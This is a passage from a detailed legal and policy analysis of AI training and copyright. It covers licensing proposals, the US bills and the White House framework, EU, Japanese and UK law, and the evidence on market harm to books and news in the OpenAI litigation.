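Under a compulsory licence, the law lets anyone use a work in return for a set fee, and the owner cannot refuse. The United States already has one for some digital music services. As IPWatchdog explains, a service reports what it has used and pays royalties into a fund for the rights holders. Three judges on the Copyright Royalty Board set the rate. The system had distributed more than $10 billion by early 2024. A version for newspapers would require AI companies to report which articles they had trained on, and the Board would decide what they owed.

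Invented numbers can illustrate what a publisher might earn. Suppose AI companies had to pay 5 per cent of their revenue from language models into a fund, and that this revenue was $20 billion a year. The fund would collect $1 billion a year. If the companies had trained on 5 trillion words whose owners could claim a share, and the fund paid equally for every word, it would pay $0.0002 per word a year. A 1,000-word article would earn 20 cents and a 100,000-word book $20, before the cost of running the scheme and any split between author and publisher. A newspaper with a million such articles would receive $200,000. At that rate, it would take more than 37 years for the book to earn $750, the minimum statutory damages for infringing it.

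Now suppose the Board decided that books and professional journalism were worth more than other text. If they made up 5 per cent of the words, or 250 billion, and received half the money, each of their words would earn ten times as much. The article would earn $2 a year, the book $200 and the newspaper $2 million.

The fund is the same size in both cases, so publishers would fight over the formula as hard as over the rate. They would also have less evidence than musicians do, because a music service can count how often it plays a song, but nobody can reliably measure how much one article contributed to a chatbot's answer. The Board would have to base payments on length, type of source or some rough measure of quality.

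Neither side wanted a compulsory licence when the Copyright Office asked about it in 2023. Most of the comments came from copyright owners, who did not want to lose the right to refuse a licence or negotiate its price. Several quoted Marybeth Peters, a former head of the Office, who had said Congress should create such licences only when "the marketplace is incapable of working". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed one because it thought AI companies should pay nothing, just as a reader owes nothing for learning from a book.

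Under extended collective licensing, which the Nordic countries developed, a collecting society that represents many owners of one kind of work negotiates a licence with the AI company, and the law extends that licence to owners who never joined the society. The company pays the society, which pays the owners, and any owner can opt out. This avoids a price set by the government and millions of separate negotiations. But it needs a society that can fairly claim to represent the owners of that kind of work, and no organisation represents everyone who writes on the web. Owners may also resent having to opt out of a deal they had no part in. Spain's government proposed such a scheme for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew it within months after creators objected. In 2015, the US Copyright Office suggested a pilot for digitising books but found too little support to pursue it.

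A duty to disclose training data pays nobody directly. Owners can learn from the disclosures whether they have a claim, which can be hard for a small publisher to find out before suing, but not whether the claim is any good. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the parties disputed whether the copying was fair use, and the authors had little need to prove that it had happened.

Finally, Congress could write an express exception for training. AI companies would then owe nothing for the training itself, though publishers could still charge for access to paywalled articles. The exception could let copyright owners opt out and try to sell licences instead. But an opt-out puts the work on the owner, and a publisher that opts out today cannot remove its articles from a model trained last year. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a Congressional Research Service report updated in November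 2026, notes that the Copyright Office has reservations about both opt-outs and compulsory licences.

### The bills in Congress

The main proposals in the 119th Congress would require consent or disclosure, but none has become law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do |
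|---|---|---|
| COPIED Act (S. 1396) | April 2025 | Create liability for training on some copyrighted material, along with rules for labelling AI-generated content |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367) | July 2025 | Let individuals sue companies that train on their work or personal data without consent |
| TRAIN Act (S. 2455 and H.R. 7209) | Senate, July 2025; House, January 2026 | Let owners demand records showing whether a developer trained on their works |
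| CLEAR Act (S. 3813) | February 2026 | Make developers notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works they train on |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Declare that training without permission is not fair use |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915 and a Senate bill) | House, July 2026; Senate, November 2026 | Make AI companies' web crawlers identify themselves |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the second bill in the table. Five days earlier, Hawley had chaired a hearing at which the lawyer Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". The novelist David Baldacci told the senators that seeing an AI system generate storylines like his felt like having everything he had created stolen, according to *How the next Congress will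 tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026).

Hawley and Blumenthal's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025) would create a right to sue that is separate from copyright. A company would need an individual's "express, prior consent" to train on any of that person's copyrighted writing, registered or not. A successful plaintiff could recover the greatest of their losses, three times the company's profits from the work, or $1,000, and could also seek punitive damages. A company could not rely on fair use, because these would not be infringement suits. The National Law Review wrote that the bill would effectively make the fair use defence meaningless.

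Only an individual can sue under the bill, which is a serious gap for publishers. A newspaper normally owns the copyright in what its staff write, but under the bill a reporter might have a claim over an investigation while the newspaper that paid for it had none.

The bill could even be used against newspapers. It also protects any information that describes a specific person or could be linked to one, and it applies to anyone who collects, uses or sells that information, not just AI companies. Read literally, it would make a newspaper liable for writing about a senator without the senator's consent. The First Amendment would presumably prevent this, but the bill has no exception for journalism. An AI company that licensed a newspaper's archive might also need permission from everyone named in it. The sponsors would have to narrow the bill considerably before it could settle the publishers'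 dispute.

The TRAIN Act is more modest. Under the House text of the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), a copyright owner could request a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court by swearing to a good-faith belief that a developer had trained on their work. If the papers were in order, the clerk would issue the subpoena, and the developer would have to hand over copies of the owner's works or records identifying them. A developer that refused would face a presumption that it had copied the work, which it could try to rebut.

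That presumption covers only copying, so the developer could still argue fair use. An owner could ask only about their own works and could not share the records without authorisation, which might make it harder for small publishers to build a case together. The bill would help publishers most before they sue, since those already in court can demand training records from the developer. Giella reports that the Authors Guild, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy support the bill. By July 2026 the House version had three cosponsors, two Republicans and a Democrat, according to PolicyRisk.

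The CLEAR Act, sponsored by Adam Schiff of California and John Curtis of Utah, would require anyone who uses a dataset to train or release a generative model to file a notice with the Copyright Office, as Snell & Wilmer's *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) explains. Copyright owners could sue a developer that failed to file, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026). Owners would not need to suspect a particular company first, but the notice would not bring them any payment.

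Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed the most direct answer to the fair use question. Her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says her draft "makes clear" that unauthorised copying to train or develop AI is not fair use, and that it includes subpoenas like those in the TRAIN Act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to this categorical rule, listing it among the provisions it argues would undermine American leadership in technology.

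Even this proposal might not decide the Times's case. Courts usually presume that a new statute applies only to later conduct, and OpenAI did the copying years ago. Publishers could argue from the phrase "makes clear" that Congress was only stating what the law already meant, but OpenAI would contest that.

News publishers have recently put much of their effort into the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis that avoids fair use altogether. According to Bilirakis's office, the bill would require crawlers to identify themselves accurately and disclose their purpose, and would let the Federal Trade Commission seek civil penalties from companies whose crawlers posed as human visitors while collecting data for generative AI. Editor and Publisher's *Over 130 news, content and tech organizations back AI bot transparency bill*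 reported that Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version in November 2026. The 131 organisations behind it include technology groups as well as publishers, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026).

New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul for signature. Digital Watch's *New York moves to curb undisclosed news scraping by AI bots* reports that the bill would also bar crawlers from damaging or overburdening news sites. Penalties could reach $15,000 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*.

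A publisher that can recognise an AI crawler can block it or charge it for access, whatever the courts decide about training. These measures are especially useful against retrieval, but they do nothing about the articles that AI companies have already copied.

### The White House framework

President Trump said in July 2025 that making AI companies pay for all the books and other content they train on was "not doable", Publishers Weekly reported. The administration took a slightly softer position in March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told Congress that the administration believes training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and said the courts should resolve the issue. It asked Congress not to do anything that would affect how judges decide whether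 training is fair use.

Complete Music Update (2026) pointed out that Blackburn's draft would do what the White House had asked Congress not to do, although she presented it as a way to put Trump's AI policy into law. Keith Kupferschmid, the head of the Copyright Alliance, welcomed the framework's recognition that people disagree about fair use (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

The Justice Department was less careful about that disagreement when it supported OpenAI in September. Its statement to Judge Stein quotes the framework's words that training "does not violate copyright laws" but omits the rest of the sentence, in which the administration says only that it "believes" this, accepts that others disagree, and leaves the issue to the courts.

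The White House did suggest one change that could help publishers. Competing newspapers that agree on a price for their articles risk breaking antitrust law, so the White House used its framework to ask Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate with AI companies as a group. But it said the legislation should not address "when or whether such licensing is required". The law firm Baker Botts reads this as a proposal to permit collective negotiation without requiring AI companies to pay.

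How much publishers could gain from such a law depends on how the courts rule on fair use. If training infringes copyright, a group of newspapers could refuse permission and demand a good price. If training is fair use, AI companies could ignore the group unless they wanted something else from it, such as access to paywalled or up-to-date articles. The proposal would help publishers with the cost of negotiating but leave the fair use question to Judge Stein and the appeals courts.

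### What foreign statutes have settled

A 2019 European Union directive includes a copyright exception for text and data mining. Research organisations may copy, for scientific research, works they can lawfully access. Anyone else may copy such works for mining, even commercially, unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. European newspapers therefore have a clearer rule than American ones, because they know they must opt out if they want to charge for training. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on.

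But the directive has left courts with much to decide, including what counts as an opt-out. In a photographer's suit against LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles image datasets, a Hamburg trial court suggested in 2024 that a plain-language notice might be enough. The appeals court took a stricter view of the same notice in December 2025. Some scholars, including Stober and Dornis, deny that the exception covers generative AI at all.

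A Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and therefore contained copies of them. It reasoned that the mining exception allows a company to copy a text to analyse it, but not to keep the text inside the finished model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting the argument that users were to blame. The decision was open to appeal.

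A week earlier, by contrast, the High Court in London had held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy" under British law because it did not store the photographs it had trained on. The technology and the legal provisions differed, so the two decisions do not strictly conflict. But together they show that a legislature can permit training and still leave judges to decide whether the finished model is a copy.

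The directive also left unclear how copyright applies to retrieval. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had given a detailed summary of its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In April 2025 the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such an answer communicates the publisher's text to the public, whether the mining exception covers the training, and whether the provider is responsible for what the chatbot displays. These questions, which are close to those before Judge Stein, remained open six years after European lawmakers passed the directive.

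Japan's exception, in force since 2019, is broader and has no opt-out. It lets anyone use a work for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. This is similar to Sag's theory of non-expressive use, written into a statute. However, the exception does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner, so a Japanese judge may still have to assess market harm much as an American judge does under factor four. Under official guidance issued in 2024, the exception also does not protect a developer that trains a model to reproduce the expression in particular works. Nor did the exception for training prevent a dispute over retrieval. In August 2025, three of Japan's largest newspapers, the Yomiuri, the Nikkei and the Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity over its use of their articles to answer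 questions.

In the UK, a 2014 copyright exception covers data mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed a commercial exception that would let rights holders opt out. Musicians, authors and newspapers opposed it. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add transparency duties to a data bill, but the government resisted. The Act that Parliament passed in June 2025 required ministers only to report on the options and their economic effects. Ministers have since backed away from their proposal, and the reform remains unfinished.

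Statutes in the EU and Japan have given developers more certainty about ordinary training than US law has. Neither statute sets a price, and neither has kept disputes over memorised text or retrieval out of court. Congress would probably get similar results from a short exception or a short ban. A statute that also dealt with memorisation, retrieval and payment would be much harder to draft and pass.

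### The case for waiting

Edward Lee, the law professor whose account of university research supports the AI companies, argued against legislation at Hawley's July 2025 hearing (Lee, 2025, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). He pointed out that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were just two of more than forty AI copyright suits then pending, and urged Congress to wait for other trial courts, the appeals courts and perhaps the Supreme Court to rule. He also worried that an overbroad amendment could harm American AI development while China was trying to overtake it. The number of suits has since risen above 150, according to a survey that the Congressional Research Service cites.

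Shira Perlmutter, who had returned as Register of Copyrights after an appeals court temporarily blocked her dismissal, made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee in May 2026. She acknowledged that fair use had produced unpredictable and divergent rulings. But Donaldson (2026) reports in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* that she thought legislation might be premature until fair use proved unable to deal with training. She expected the growing market for licences to reduce some of the uncertainty, and she doubted that Congress could easily find workable language for section 107.

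Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was less willing to wait. He compared the situation with patent law, where court decisions have made fewer inventions patentable than Congress intended. He feared that judges could likewise reshape copyright while Congress did nothing. His concern is reasonable, because a Supreme Court ruling for OpenAI would put AI companies in a strong position, and publishers would then need Congress to take away a right the companies already had. Tillis did not seek re-election in 2026, so publishers will have to find another senator to make this argument.

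Perlmutter was more open to legislation on indirect liability. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided earlier in 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed when a company is liable for its customers' infringement. She told the senators that this had left "a bit of a hole in the law". Under that ruling, an AI company might escape liability when its chatbot regurgitates publishers' articles if a court concludes that the user who prompted the chatbot, not the company, made the infringing copy, unless Congress changes the rule.

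Legislating early could also lock in a rule that suits one side before anyone knows much about its effects. The ban in Blackburn's summary covers all unauthorised training, and the summary mentions no separate rule for universities or for models that do not compete with the works they were trained on. An express exception for training could equally protect a product that replaces newspapers. The harm to publishers' markets is still in dispute, and a judge can respond to new evidence in the next case more quickly than Congress can amend a statute.

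Waiting also hurts publishers more than AI companies. AI companies can keep selling their models while the suits continue, whereas a struggling local newspaper may close before it learns whether it had a claim. Voluntary licensing helps the publishers that AI companies want to deal with, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these have tended to be large rights holders. For smaller publishers, disclosure and crawler rules are worth having now because they would be useful whichever way the courts rule on training.

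Congress could also settle the narrower question of whether fair use requires a lawfully made copy. Lee observed that several other exceptions in the Copyright Act have this requirement but section 107 does not, which he considers a reason for judges not to invent one. Congress could add it for commercial AI training, as the EU did by requiring lawful access. That would largely resolve the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria over pirated books without deciding whether training is fair, though Congress would need to protect companies that unknowingly copy infringing web pages. None of the proposals in the table does this.

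## Whether AI training harms the market for books and news

Publishers and AI companies disagree most sharply over factor four, which concerns how the copying affects a work's market or value. They dispute which losses count in law and whether any have occurred. There is not yet good public evidence that training has reduced sales of the books, or visits to the news sites, at issue in *In re OpenAI*. Researchers have found signs that AI-written novels are crowding self-published fiction and that AI search summaries reduce clicks, but neither finding closely fits the claims about OpenAI's training. The result may therefore depend on which side has the burden of proof.

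### Three theories of harm

Substitution occurs when people use the copy, or what the model writes, in place of the original. Lost licence fees are the payments AI companies would otherwise have made for permission to train. Market dilution is the theory that large numbers of AI-written works take sales from human authors even when none of them copies their words.

| Theory | What has to be true | Who accepts it | Who rejects it |
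|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | People get the work's protected expression from the copy or the model, and so stop paying for the original | Every court, and OpenAI in principle | Nobody; the dispute is over the facts |
| Lost licence fees | A market for training licences exists or is likely to develop, and owners are entitled to charge for this use | Judge Bibas; the Copyright Office, where licensing is workable | Judges Alsup and Chhabria; OpenAI; Sag |
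| Market dilution | AI-written works take sales from human ones, and training on the human works helped to cause this | The Copyright Office; Judge Chhabria, in remarks that did not decide his case | Judge Alsup; the Justice Department; OpenAI; Sag |

The Second Circuit's most useful recent decision for publishers on proving market harm is *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, had scanned print books and lent the digital copies for free. The court held that the Archive had to prove its copies did not compete with the publishers' books, and it was willing to infer harm without sales data from the publishers. The book authors suing OpenAI rely on this decision in *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (Nelson, 2026). The news publishers likewise told Judge Stein in October that the burden is on OpenAI and Microsoft, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers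 ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

The court in *Hachette* could easily infer market harm because the Archive offered readers the same books, complete and free. Asking ChatGPT to plan a holiday does not obviously replace buying a novel. Judge Stein could therefore follow *Hachette* on who bears the burden of proof and still require more than logic before finding that training hurt the authors' sales.

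### Visits to news sites

The news publishers' experts say that ChatGPT substitutes for news because it satisfies people's demand for information. Even if they are right, not every lost reader counts as market harm in a fair use analysis. In *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Second Circuit accepted that some people would find the fact they needed in a snippet and never buy the book, but it thought such losses would generally fall outside factor four because copyright does not protect facts.

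OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) relies heavily on that passage and also quotes a 2025 opinion in which Judge Stein said that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. If a reader asks ChatGPT who won an election and then skips the Times's report, the Times loses a visit, but that probably isn't harm that counts under factor four unless the answer also included some of the report's protected expression.

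Avi Goldfarb, an economist whom OpenAI retained, used data on individual users to test whether taking up ChatGPT affected their visits to the publishers' websites, and he found no effect. Two of the publishers, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, had too few users in the data for this method, so he examined their overall web traffic instead and again found no effect. The publishers' experts criticised his analysis but, according to OpenAI, presented no empirical study of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic.

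His study is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a newspaper's traffic rises and falls for many reasons. But people who take up ChatGPT may differ from those who do not in ways that also affect how much news they read. The result also reflects all use of ChatGPT, including its web browsing, so it cannot isolate the effect of training. If the finding is sound, it helps OpenAI on both training and browsing, at least for the period he studied. It cannot show what will happen if people come to rely on chatbots for much more of their news.

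The publishers' finances are weaker evidence for OpenAI. The Times has more than 12 million subscribers and is on course for its target of 15 million by the end of 2027. Its revenue has grown substantially since ChatGPT appeared. Ziff Davis, which owns technology and gaming sites, increased its revenue by 3.5 per cent in 2025. These figures rule out a collapse, but the Times also sells games and recipes, and it might have grown faster without ChatGPT. An expert for the publishers described how traffic had changed at the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis since ChatGPT's release, but the figures are under seal.

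The age of the articles is another problem for the Times. More than 95 per cent of the articles it is suing over appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. Training a model on a 1974 report about a city budget does not by itself make the model a substitute for current news. The Times can argue that its archive is also valuable, but that argument would make this part of its case mostly about licence fees.

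According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, the Times also says its suit differs from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that the AI companies' output competed with their work. This difference helps the Times most where ChatGPT answers questions about current events, which a model cannot do from old training text alone.

### Sales of books

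The book authors say ChatGPT can summarise their novels and outline sequels. OpenAI (2026) replied, in its separate motion on the books, that nobody who wants to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page novel *The Corrections* will settle for a short summary, and that Wikipedia and Goodreads offer similar summaries for free. That seems right for novels. A summary could do more damage to a self-help or business book, whose readers may want only the advice, though copyright does not protect the advice itself.

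Gregory Leonard, OpenAI's economist in the authors' case, found no systematic fall in the sales trend of the books in the suit after OpenAI launched its products, and no significant effect on the prices he studied. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI's models had not trained on and found no significant difference. OpenAI says the authors offered no empirical analysis in reply.

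Leonard's control group is well suited to testing whether ChatGPT replaced the particular books it had learned from, since sales of those books should then have fallen relative to the others. It is badly suited to detecting market dilution. If large numbers of AI-written thrillers entered the market, all thrillers would lose sales, whether or not a model had trained on them, and the comparison would show no difference. Only his analysis of the overall trend could reveal that harm. He also left out some of the authors' books, partly because they sold too few copies, and less popular books may be the ones most at risk.

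Microsoft offered similar evidence on 23 November. Print sales of 125 of the authors' books, all from before 2017, declined more slowly after the launch of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot than they had before, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a book's sales often drop quickly at first and then level off. Sales of an ageing group of books could therefore decline more slowly even if the books were losing some readers to AI.

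The authors also count as harm the sales they lost when OpenAI downloaded books from the shadow library LibGen instead of buying them. OpenAI answers that it might have borrowed the books from libraries or bought them second-hand, and that one lost sale per title is too small to matter. The second argument is weak because a judge has to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and widespread downloading from shadow libraries would plainly hurt book sales. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed on whether a judge may consider the downloading separately from the training.

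### Lost licence fees and the circularity objection

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called the claim to lost licensing fees circular. An AI company owes a fee only if its use is not fair, so if the use is fair, the publisher has lost nothing it was entitled to. 2 Live Crew did not pay for its parody, and if that had counted as harm, the fourth fair use factor, market harm, could never favor a parodist.

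In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted licence fees only from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". The photocopying licences in that case qualified, and the book authors say training licences now do too. Their *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* reports more than 120 publicly disclosed agreements between AI companies and content providers, and notes that the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold those photocopying licences, now offers AI licences.

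OpenAI relies on another Second Circuit decision, *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006). Dorling Kindersley failed to agree a fee with the copyright owner of Grateful Dead concert posters, then reproduced them at a small size in an illustrated history of the band. The court found the use transformative and refused to count the lost fee as market harm, even though the publisher had paid other owners for images. It said copyright owners cannot keep others out of a market for transformative uses simply by starting to sell licences in it.

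The two decisions are consistent if a judge first decides the purpose of the copying. The fees counted in *Texaco* because the company's scientists used the articles much as subscribers did, but not in the poster case, where the copying had a new purpose. Lost revenue can still count when the purpose is partly transformative, as Fox's did in *TVEyes*.

In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office thought unlicensed training should count against an AI company where licences are available to meet its needs, but that there is no market to harm where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable. What AI companies are actually buying therefore matters a lot.

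### What AI companies have paid for

The prices of most agreements are confidential. The Wall Street Journal reported the approximate value of the News Corp and New York Times deals below, Wiley disclosed its own to investors, and HarperCollins's terms became public when it offered them to authors.

| Agreement | What the AI company received | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and OpenAI, July 2023 | Part of AP's archive of news stories | Undisclosed |
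| Axel Springer and OpenAI, December 2023 | Articles for training, and summaries with links in ChatGPT | Undisclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Current and archived articles, including for use in answers | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology |
| Wiley and an unnamed technology company, 2024 | Previously published academic and professional books, for training | $23 million |
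| HarperCollins and Microsoft, November 2024 | Selected older titles, for training, if the author agreed | $5,000 a title for three years, split equally with the author |
| New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | News, recipes and sports coverage, for training and for display in Amazon's products | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The Copyright Alliance cites several of these agreements, along with music and photography licences, as evidence of robust markets. But most of the news deals combine permission to train with something OpenAI or Amazon would have to buy anyway, such as a live feed, access behind a paywall or the right to show excerpts. Sag, whose brief formally supports neither party, argues that licences granting access or avoiding a lawsuit do not prove there is a broader market for training. On his blog, he accepts that a market is developing for a few concentrated sources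 such as Reddit, but says it will not extend to the trillions of words a leading model needs.

The book licences are harder for Sag to explain away. Microsoft agreed to pay $5,000 for each HarperCollins title, when it could have bought a copy for a few dollars. It may have been paying partly for protection against being sued, as Sag suggests, but it evidently thought permission to train on an ordinary older book was worth having. OpenAI claims that the cost of licensing one work, or even a group of works, would far exceed what the work adds to a model. That is believable for a stranger's blog post, but much less so for books from a publisher that can license thousands of titles in one contract.

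The authors' lawyers also put the industry's total spending on book licences and compensation at well over $1 billion. That figure is weaker evidence about the market than it seems, because it includes payments for past use. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books would be enough to reach it without any voluntary licences.

### Market dilution

The third theory began to receive official support in 2025. The Copyright Office noted that section 107 refers to any "effect" on a work's potential market, and reasoned that the speed and scale of AI writing could dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in the training data. It acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. Less than seven weeks later, Judge Chhabria adopted much the same reasoning in *Kadrey*, writing that "indirect substitution is still substitution" if a reader buys an AI-written romance instead of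 one by a human author. Meta still won, because the authors had no evidence of such dilution.

Chhabria also suggested that future plaintiffs would need to show whether AI-written and human-written books compete in the same markets, how much this has reduced sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow. He thought that well-known writers had less to fear, since their readers look for them by name. That reasoning could weaken the case of the authors suing OpenAI, who include Franzen and George R.R. Martin, even though Chhabria is the judge most sympathetic to their theory.

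The Justice Department told Judge Stein that Chhabria's discussion was unnecessary to his ruling and written without briefing from the parties. As Sag recounts, the department also called the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare" and borrowed Edward Lee's argument that nobody can own a genre. On this view, a romance writer has no right to be free of competition from other romances, whoever or whatever wrote them.

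Sag argues in his brief that individual rights are poorly suited to speculative collective harms. Copyright protects individual works, but large numbers of AI novels would hurt every novelist in the genre, including those whose books were never used for training. He accepts that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances, so his position is slightly less categorical than the department's.

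Authors Alliance, the nonprofit that also criticised the *Ross* decision, worries about where the theory would lead. It warns in its brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). An essay in Lawfare argues that courts should not presume harm, because new media have sometimes enlarged the market for older works and made those works more valuable.

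The authors reply that the statute protects the incentive to write, and they repeat Chhabria's point about the scale of machine writing. This argument is stronger than its critics allow, because Congress wrote factor four in terms of markets and did not limit it to copies. But the authors also have to connect the volume of machine-written books to the copying of their own. On factor one, they argue that OpenAI could have built a working general-purpose model without their books. If so, that model might also have written passable romances, and many of the competing books would exist anyway. The authors can plausibly say that training on good novels made the models better at fiction, but they would need to show how much better.

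Market dilution is also a weak theory of harm for most news, because a model trained on old articles cannot report this morning's court hearing unless it retrieves someone's account of it. The theory fits gardening columns better, since a model can write those in large numbers without retrieving anything.

### The study of AI-written books

The most detailed attempt to measure dilution is *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, was an expert for the authors suing OpenAI. One co-author, Jane Ginsburg, is the copyright professor whom Charlesworth quotes against the AI companies.

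Researchers drew a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre fiction e-books released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran each book's full text through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and sorted the books by how much of the text it flagged. A major publisher supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged made up 20 per cent of the sample but earned only 11.3 per cent of the revenue around launch. Their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

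Low average sales do not show whether AI-written books hurt human authors. Suppose 1,000 human-written novels earn $10 million, or an average of $10,000 each, and then 1,000 AI-written novels arrive and earn $1 million. If readers spend no more than before, the human-written novels earn an average of $9,000. If the $1 million is new spending, they still average $10,000. Average revenue across all the novels falls by about half in both cases, so researchers have to look at the human-written books separately.

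Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale, which puts older and newer releases on the same footing. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of eight groups of genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI had arrived last and spread least, and where revenue rose 35 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues think this pattern makes a general downturn an unlikely explanation.

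The number of released books in the sample grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold, but this gap is weaker evidence than it first appears. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so even a constant number of new books each quarter would have produced a 13-fold increase in the number of books. Old titles also keep selling a few copies after their main earnings are over, so the number of books on sale would grow faster than revenue even without AI. Comparing launch periods avoids both problems, but the result depends heavily on a single genre group that went the other way, and revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell.

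Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only an association and that the size of the effect is specific to Amazon. They also say readers may have gained from more choice and lower prices. In an earlier study that they summarise, the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books had almost tripled since 2022, and that books flagged as AI-written on the basis of short previews had lower ratings and weaker sales. The two studies are compatible because many books that each sell poorly can together take a noticeable share of a market.

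On 6 October 2026, Judge Stein barred the authors from relying on the paper in their class actions and struck a supplementary report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski. Albanese reported that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Chakrabarty failed to disclose a conflict over the study's funding, which he denies. The companies contended that the authors' lawyers had paid for the research. The authors suing OpenAI and the researchers who wrote the paper denied this in sworn statements, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026).

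Four days after the authors told the judge they would no longer rely on the paper, he granted the companies' motion "without opposition" in a one-paragraph order. He did not decide who was right about the funding, find the research wrong, or rule on the authors' other evidence of market harm. But the authors have lost the study that came closest to answering Chhabria's questions, and other plaintiffs who cite it can expect the same challenge.

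Even with the study in evidence, the authors would have needed more proof. The study covers self-published genre fiction, most of which competes with other cheap e-books, and it does not identify which company's model wrote any of the books. It would help a little-known romance writer much more than it would help Franzen.

### Retrieval and AI search summaries

News publishers have more reason to fear products that fetch their current articles. A Pew Research Center study published in July 2025 tracked the browsing of 900 American adults that March. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 per cent of those visits. Some of this difference may come from the kinds of questions that trigger summaries, and Pew counted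 clicks to all sorts of websites, not just newspapers.

In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman found that traffic to news publishers declined moderately after August 2024, though the decline alone does not show that AI caused it. They also estimated that large publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers lost about 14 per cent of their human visitors compared with those that did not.

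Neither study measures harm from training. A search engine can summarise this morning's story using a model that never trained on the newspaper, and a model trained on the newspaper may never retrieve another of its articles. The summaries studied are also Google's, not OpenAI's. But *Campbell* requires a judge to ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so the publishers could cite Google as an example of retrieval on a very large scale.

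In its defence, OpenAI says its browsing feature takes facts from several pages and limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. It says that for over 96 per cent of the alleged copies, it received only a short search-result snippet from Microsoft's Bing and never requested the article. It adds that publishers who objected could have blocked its crawler. The publishers reply that copyright does not require them to opt out, and that they did object through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

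Lost licence fees are also a better argument against retrieval than against training, because the circularity objection is weaker when the copying resembles that in *Texaco*. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in a brief supporting neither side that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers likely is not.

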